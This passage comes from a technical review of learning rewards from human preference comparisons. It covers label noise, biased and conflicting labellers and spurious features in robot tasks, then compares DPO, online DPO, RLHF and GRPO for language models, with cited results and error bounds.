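If people mislabel each comparison with probability p, every win rate moves towards one half, but none crosses it while p is below 0.5. Enough labels will therefore still show which segment people prefer. The distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 1.6 for 10% mistakes, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. The sizes of differences in return are harder to recover than the order of the segments. With 10% mistakes, no win rate can exceed 90%, so a learner that ignores the mistakes will underestimate large differences.

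*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites estimates that between 5% and 38% of labels are wrong and that labellers disagree about 25% of the time. If two people share a goal and make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 25% disagreement implies a mistake rate of about 15%.

To test the effect, Rajaram and colleagues randomly flipped some of the existing human labels for six D4RL datasets. Their method, SARA, ignores which segments formed a pair. It trains a network to summarise the preferred segments as one list of numbers and the rejected segments as another, and to keep the two lists far apart. The reward at each step is the similarity between the behaviour so far and the preferred summary. A mislabelled segment has little influence if it doesn't resemble the other preferred ones. The table shows scores averaged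 over the six datasets. The oracle, IQL trained with the true rewards, averaged 76.2.

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | SARA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 70.7 |

Both methods match the oracle with the original labels, and SARA still does with a fifth of them flipped. This is weaker evidence that human labels hold enough information than it seems, because SARA also matched the oracle on two datasets whose labels held very little. With 40% of the labels flipped, each label carries at most 0.03 bits about the original answer. The medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d have only 100 labels each, which gives at most about 3 bits for each dataset. SARA scored 83.4 and 109.0 on them, slightly above the oracle's 80.8 and 107.6.

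Three bits could be enough to distinguish expert from medium behaviour, or the policy may have depended very little on the labels. The learned rewards support the second explanation for at least one match. On Hopper medium-expert with no flipped labels, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the true rewards, but the policy scored 89.6. However, a well-shaped reward can also correlate poorly with the true one. Training with half of the labels flipped, which would make them no more informative than coin tosses, would help to show which explanation is right.

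### When people don't add up rewards

Some human errors are systematic. If a person consistently judges segments by something other than their total reward, more labels only reinforce the learner's wrong estimate of that total. Kim and colleagues point out that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, and that what they see early in a segment can change how they judge the rest.

Suppose one robot runs steadily and gets a reward of 0.5 at each of 20 steps, for a return of 10. Another gets 0.6 at 19 steps and −0.4 at one step where it stumbles, for a return of 11. If a viewer weights the stumble five times as much as any other step, the second robot's total drops to 11.4 − 2 = 9.4, and the viewer prefers the steady robot every time. An ordinary reward model can fit this preference only by giving the stumble a reward below −1.4. A policy trained on that reward would give up too much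 speed to avoid stumbling.

Preference Transformer can attribute the viewer's reaction to a high weight instead of a low reward. After training, its weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. The policy then learns from the rewards without the weights. But the labels depend only on each reward multiplied by its weight, so they can't show whether a stumble is very bad or merely very noticeable. The model has to divide the effect between reward and weight without direct evidence.

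Kim and colleagues also compared their own labels with ones that a program computed from the task reward, and found frequent disagreement on every task. In their AntMaze example, the person considered which way the ant was heading, which the program missed. AntMaze gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so any two segments that end short of it would tie if labeled by that reward alone. The human label is more useful here because it doesn't follow the recorded reward. The regret model describes people who consider where a segment leads better than the Bradley–Terry model of summed rewards does.

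### Pooling people who want different things

If labellers disagree because they have different goals, each label can be correct and the pooled labels can still mislead a learner. Suppose 100 people compare a fast way of running with a steady one, and a common scale can measure how much each person cares.

| Group | People | Preferred way of running | Strength of preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
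| Majority | 60 | Fast | 0.2 | 12 |
| Minority | 40 | Steady | 3 | 120 |

The steady way is better by 108 in total, or 1.08 per person. If everyone votes without mistakes, the fast way wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model then rates the fast way higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a policy trained on that reward will choose the fast way. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

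A different population could have produced the same labels. If all 100 people preferred the fast way by 0.41 and chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the fast way would also win 60% of the time, and running fast would be right. The labels therefore aren't enough to choose between the two policies.

Noise can correct the result here, because people choose more consistently when they feel more strongly. With Bradley–Terry noise at a sharpness of 1, members of the majority choose the fast way 55% of the time and members of the minority only 5%. The fast way gets 35% of the votes overall, so the reward model correctly favours the steady way. Above a sharpness of about 8, the majority chooses the fast way so consistently that it wins most of the votes again.

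None of the experiments with human labels tested what happens when labelers want different things. Pooling labels from six people helped in Shin and colleagues' maze, but all six were teaching the same goal. Yuan and colleagues filtered out labels that conflicted with the experts' standard, which would also remove labels from workers who wanted something else. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that their method could use more than two groups of segments, such as preferred fast ones, preferred slow ones and rejected ones. They note that testing this would require new datasets with several criteria.

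### Features mistaken for the goal

A learner can infer the wrong reward even when all the labels come from one person who has a clear goal and makes no mistakes. If an irrelevant feature always accompanies success in the data, the labels fit a reward for that feature as well as they fit the real goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call this failure *reward confusion*.

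In three of the six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a perfect sign of success in the recordings. A reward model may then learn to reward calm water, and the policy can earn that reward by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, a coincidence holds in 90% of the training environments but not in the tests. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the tests.

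Chen and colleagues trained reward models offline and then trained policies online with the learned rewards. The results varied greatly between runs, mainly because some reward models learned the wrong goal. On the task with lava, standard training earned 8.7 ± 12.8 over five runs. Their own method chooses the recordings whose rank would reveal most about the reward and inserts them into a ranked list. It earned 17.7 ± 2.0 with the same number of comparisons. Every method did badly on a task where the agent has to go to a particular door.

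Better-chosen comparisons can help only if the record contains a case where one feature appears without the other, such as an agent that stops halfway. Otherwise, both rewards predict every possible label equally well. The oracle has an advantage when the record contains such cases but nobody compared them, because it has the true reward for every recorded step.

Training on many labels doesn't prevent a reward model from learning the wrong reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models trained on 52,326 different comparisons. They predicted new comparisons about as accurately as the ones they were trained on, but policies trained on them performed far worse than policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards still scored the bad policies above the good ones. Testing on held-out labels doesn't reveal this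 problem if those labels come from the same kind of behaviour as the training labels, because the misleading feature is still correlated with success there.

These policies could move toward behaviour that the labels did not cover. Pessimism in offline training should limit the damage, but it helps less if the recorded behaviour is varied and the labels cover only a small part of it.

### When the written reward is a poor statement of the goal

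These all count as failures only if the true reward describes the goal correctly. For HalfCheetah it does by definition, because the task is to earn that reward. In driving, a reward function is only somebody's attempt to describe good driving, so a policy that matches the oracle may have the same faults.

Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward function for three simulated driving tasks and revised it several times. It has eight parts, including 20 points for reaching the destination and penalties of 40 for a collision and 0.3 for each tenth of a second. They then compared policies by how often each completed the task.

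| Task | Written reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Coping with cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On the left turn, the crowd-trained policy beat the oracle by 17 percentage points. In one example, the oracle's car failed to slow down and hit the car in front, while the crowd-trained car waited and then crossed safely. The policy trained on synthetic labels, which were generated from the written reward, did no better than the oracle, even though every policy was trained with IQL. The crowd-trained policy's lead therefore seems to come from what people noticed rather than from learning a reward from comparisons. However, the oracle was ahead on the other two tasks, and each method was run only three times.

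Yuan and colleagues also found that crowd labels led to higher average scores than synthetic ones in all five Atari games they tested, and suggest that people notice details that a simple reward misses. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. They were larger in Qbert (11,302 against 8,171) and Breakout (33.5 against 3.0). The crowd-trained policy roughly matched the oracle in Qbert, but in Breakout the oracle scored 79.9.

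For some goals, nobody has a suitable reward, so a policy trained on human labels can't be compared with one trained on true rewards. Human labels can still be enough to teach a new behaviour. Kim and colleagues used 300 of them to teach the Hopper robot to do a double backflip. A reward that scores each moment in isolation can't reflect how many rotations the robot has completed, and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model failed to learn the trick. In Shin and colleagues' study, all six people taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although the recorded data contained no complete circle.

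Researchers then have to judge success another way, such as by asking people to compare the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy produced it. Yuan and colleagues trained a walking robot to move in ways that were human-like to different degrees, and showed five people three clips. All five correctly picked the most human-like clip, and four picked the least. Such a test can still miss errors that the judges share with the labellers. If both overreact to a stumble, the judges will approve of a robot that is too cautious. Counting collisions or completed journeys avoids this problem, but only where the goal includes something countable.

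## The same question in language model training

A language model is a policy too. The prompt is the state, a whole answer is the action, and the reward is one number for the answer. People nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, which means comparing two actions in the same state.

Developers first trained on human comparisons because most requests have no reward function. *G3PO* (2026) describes a shift towards rewards that come from checking answers against known ones. In mathematics, for example, an answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers can train an oracle directly on this reward or use it to build preference pairs. Where no such check exists, they can treat the scores of a chosen "gold" reward model as the true reward and use them to label the pairs. The labels are synthetic in both cases, as they were for the simulated robots.

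### Direct Preference Optimization

The usual two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref a reference policy, normally the model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the new policy generates. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so the penalty has a similar effect to pessimism. In this formula β is the strength of the penalty, not the sharpness of the preferences.

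Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches a policy without a separate reward model. The derivation has three steps:

1. The objective equals −β KL(π‖π\*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π, where π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Its maximum is therefore at π = π\*. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
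3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

Writing π for the policy in training, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The cancellation is what makes the method practical. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out, nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer.

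DPO's loss closely resembles the one that Hejna and colleagues used for robots, except that DPO measures each probability relative to the reference. A smaller β, like a smaller α in their loss, makes the policy favour the better answer more strongly for the same win rate.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy under three assumptions. First, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, where the policy's reward is β log(π/π_ref). Second, training finds the exact optimum at every stage. Third, the policy network can represent the optimal policies. The result then holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, because both methods fit the same preference model to the same labels.

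### A gap that missing information cannot explain

In practice the two methods often produce different results. In the newest controlled test, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) built a gold reward model from Mistral-7B. They used it to label pairs of assistant answers, with Bradley–Terry noise, and to judge the final policies. They then trained two small language models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, in two ways.

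Offline DPO trained the policy only on the fixed pairs. Iterative DPO first fitted a separate reward model to those pairs. Then, in each of three rounds, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on new pairs made from the best and worst answers. Iterative DPO performed better than offline DPO at both model sizes, even though the gold model had labelled only the original pairs and the learned reward model started from the same network as the policy.

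Part of the advantage came from having a separate reward model. It predicted the gold model's preference probabilities better than the reward implied by the DPO policy did, and it was more accurate on newly written answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a method, DP3O, that fits a preference model to the fixed pairs and trains the policy on both that model's predicted probabilities and the recorded winners. If one answer would win 60% of the time, a good prediction is close to 0.6, but a single label shows only a win or a loss. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

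DP3O generates no new answers during training, so outdated data can't fully explain why offline DPO performs worse. But DP3O's preference model comes from a "helper" language model, and a helper more capable than the policy could add knowledge from its own earlier training. The controlled comparison between offline and iterative DPO avoids this problem by starting both networks from the same point.

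Swamy and colleagues explain why the gap is surprising. The data-processing inequality implies that a reward model fitted to the comparisons can't add information about people's preferences, and neither can new answers labeled by that model.

They nevertheless found the same gap when training small language models to write summaries. To rule out differences between training algorithms, they used DPO for both the online and offline methods. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the two that a learned reward model ranked first and last. It beat offline DPO after the same number of updates, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved policies that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

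They then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online methods stay closer to the reference | Use the same penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
| More samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly triple the training data with new prompts | Hardly any improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all the original pairs from one policy | Online training still improved the offline policy |
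| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Test them on familiar kinds of answers too | They were also more accurate there |

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model scores the finished answer. DPO's implied reward is a sum over *tokens*, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, and the right probability for each token depends on everything that could follow it. The implied reward therefore behaves like a value function Q, which is harder to learn. In a maze, a few successful routes can be enough to show that reaching the exit is good, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

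Using the same network for both tasks doesn't remove this difference, because training tends to find simple functions first. The two-stage method learns a simple reward and then searches only among policies optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. The gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of their dataset.

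Three further results support the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. When the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them simple too, online training gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary occur in the same order in a human-written one. Computing ROUGE-L requires the human-written summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it to get a perfect score.

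The results of these last two tests may have other explanations. A reward model cannot predict the human summary for a new prompt, so online training may have failed with ROUGE-L only because the reward model was inaccurate. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement. The ROUGE-L score could still rise somewhat, since a second pass of offline DPO increased it slightly.

BRL's success without a reward model is consistent with this account, because its labels still go to an algorithm that plans ahead with a value function. DPO has to learn the results of planning directly from the comparisons.

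### Pairs built from correct and incorrect answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared training on preference pairs with training directly on rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers, and a program checked each final answer. For DPO, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

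The direct reward training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each incorrect one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

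The researchers also trained the model to follow everyday instructions, using a published reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score the answers. GRPO used the scores themselves, while DPO used only the best and worst answers to each prompt.

The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and results on two instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

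| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new pairs from a model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| The same, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| The same, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| The same, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
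| GRPO, direct reward | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With refreshed pairs, DPO matches GRPO on mathematics. This isn't strong evidence that learners don't need the details of a reward, because these pairs lose very little information about the reward. Every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so the label reveals both rewards exactly. DPO misses only how many of the other sampled answers were correct. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and the results hardly changed.

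The instruction task is a better test, because keeping only the best and worst answers discards the size of the difference between them and all the scores in between. DPO with new pairs at every step still beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but trailed it on Arena-Hard. This is consistent with the idea that a good policy doesn't need all the information in the scores. However, the benchmarks don't measure the training reward. Athene-RM-8B gives long answers higher rewards, so a policy that earned more reward could still do worse on the benchmarks. Online DPO on the instruction task lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

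DPO with fixed pairs achieves only 51% to 59% of GRPO's improvement on the three mathematics tests. DPO's improvement is measured against the starting model, not a model trained on wrong rewards, so some of it could come from practice with the required answer format rather than from the labels. Training on pairs with randomly chosen winners would show how much of the improvement occurs without correct labels.

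GRPO also differs from a strict reward oracle for the fixed pairs, which would train on the original answers with their rewards of 0 and 1. As GRPO's policy improves, it writes new answers and the checker marks them, so GRPO learns from more marked answers than offline DPO does. Without a run of the strict oracle, it is hard to separate two possible causes of a gap between GRPO and offline DPO: the fixed pairs lack the checker's marks on later answers, and they consist of answers that the improved policy may no longer write.

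Refreshing the pairs corrects both problems. A model that often drops minus signs at first will learn from its early pairs to stop. If most of its remaining errors are in fractions, the old pairs may contain few examples of them. New answers from the current model will contain more, and the checker's labels add information that was not in the original data. The argument that new samples are redundant doesn't apply here, because it assumes the new samples are labeled by a reward model fitted to the old data.

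DPO did as well with answers from a model updated only every 100 steps as with answers from the latest model. At 64 problems per step, the model answered 6,400 problems between updates.

The mathematics result is less clear because the researchers regularly updated the reference policy in the runs with refreshed pairs but not in the run with fixed pairs. When they left the reference unchanged in online training, answers became extremely short and the reward fell, so the changing reference may account for some of the advantage of refreshing the pairs. On the instruction task, the reference stayed fixed in every run, and refreshing the pairs still raised the AlpacaEval score from 53.2 to 83.1.

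### Pairs that no longer fit the policy

A correct label can be of little use if the model would never write either answer. *P²-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce false statements about images, measures how well preference pairs fit the model before training. Pairs from an existing human-feedback dataset averaged −58.5, where a large negative value means a poor fit. Two kinds of pairs based on the model's own answers averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The score measures how far the answers are from the model's own behaviour, so the human labels may have been just as accurate. It doesn't show how much that distance lowers final performance.

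According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), updating the comparison pairs can reveal ranking errors that fixed pairs hide, but training is still limited to what the model writes. If the model never writes a correct solution to a problem, the checker has no correct answer to put in a pair.

New pairs can even make the result worse if the labeller isn't reliable on them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that its DPO method, with a weak language model as the labeller, did consistently better with fixed pairs than with new ones. As the policy changed, its answers became less like those the labeller had been trained on, and the labels became less reliable. The checker in mathematics doesn't have this problem, because it compares the final result with a known answer.

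Another reason to keep the pairs fixed is that online training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training a research agent on about 21,000 fixed pairs to avoid this expense. The pairs came from the agent's own attempts, so they resembled the policy's output at least at the start of training. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on research tasks like these, which require long-range planning.

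### Answers that nobody compared

With fixed pairs, DPO can also favour answers that are missing from the data, the same weakness that led Hejna and colleagues to modify their loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time and never C. The data then compare only A with B, so the loss doesn't limit how often the trained policy writes C.

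*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail in this way even if its implied rewards for A and B are each nearly correct, not merely the difference between them. If both true rewards are 0, β is 0.1 and each implied reward is 0.05 too low, the policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 each, which leaves 39% for C. The KL penalty for this policy is infinite because the reference never writes C, but this doesn't affect DPO's loss, which is computed only on recorded answers.

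RLHF measures the penalty on answers the policy generates, so it would detect C immediately. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, Song and colleagues prove that the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. RLHF therefore needs good coverage only of policies within that distance, while DPO needs it for every possible policy.

This result is compatible with the proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. That proof assumes that both methods can express the same reward functions, whereas Song and colleagues limit the size of RLHF's rewards but not DPO's. If the reward model could give C an unlimited reward, RLHF could fail too.

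The data here lack information about C. New, unlabelled answers let the penalty keep the policy away from C, though they don't supply the missing information. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on such answers to ordinary DPO.

| Model size | Method | Win rate for summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
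| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO wins more often than DPO with no additional preference labels. It still does worse than full online RLHF, so the missing penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

Moving towards an answer outside the data can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example in which B's features lie halfway between those of A and those of C, an answer outside the data. If B beats A and the reward is linear in the features, C must be better still. DPO can then correctly raise the probability of C while lowering the probabilities of both A and B. Whether this helps depends on whether the true reward follows the same features.

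### What the error bounds depend on

How many comparisons each method needs depends partly on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. Apart from constants and the cost of the KL penalty, the shortfall from n comparisons scales as

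$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The table gives these values for β = 0.1 and 100 reward features. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO, 100 policy features | DPO, 1,000 policy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

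RLHF does better when comparisons are scarce or the reward is much simpler than the policy, which is consistent with the explanation that judging is easier than writing. DPO can overtake it with enough data. A larger β also reduces DPO's error, but it keeps the policy closer to the reference. With the β that best balances these effects, DPO's shortfall scales as √(d_P/n), and which method does better depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features.

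DPO has another advantage if no reward model in the class can express the true reward. RLHF's guarantee then includes an error that more comparisons can't remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as the dataset grows, if the policy class is suitable. These results are for simple linear models, so they don't predict the size of the gap for a real language model.

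The loss function also matters. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, derive a bound that improves with better coverage and with a more sharply curved loss. DPO's logistic loss is nearly flat where one answer almost always wins, so it does little to correct a policy that exaggerates an already large difference. Overstating the log-odds between two answers by 3 raises the average loss by 0.86 if the answers are equally good, but by only 0.014 if the true log-odds are 5.

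A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. For an answer that wins with probability p, the squared loss that Agarwal and colleagues analyse recovers 2p − 1, while the logistic loss recovers the log-odds. BRL also transforms a win rate into 2p − 1, but here the transformation applies to one pair of answers. The squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of preferences than Bradley–Terry, but it produced better policies than the logistic loss on a summarisation benchmark. Leaving out the reference policy made the results slightly but consistently worse.
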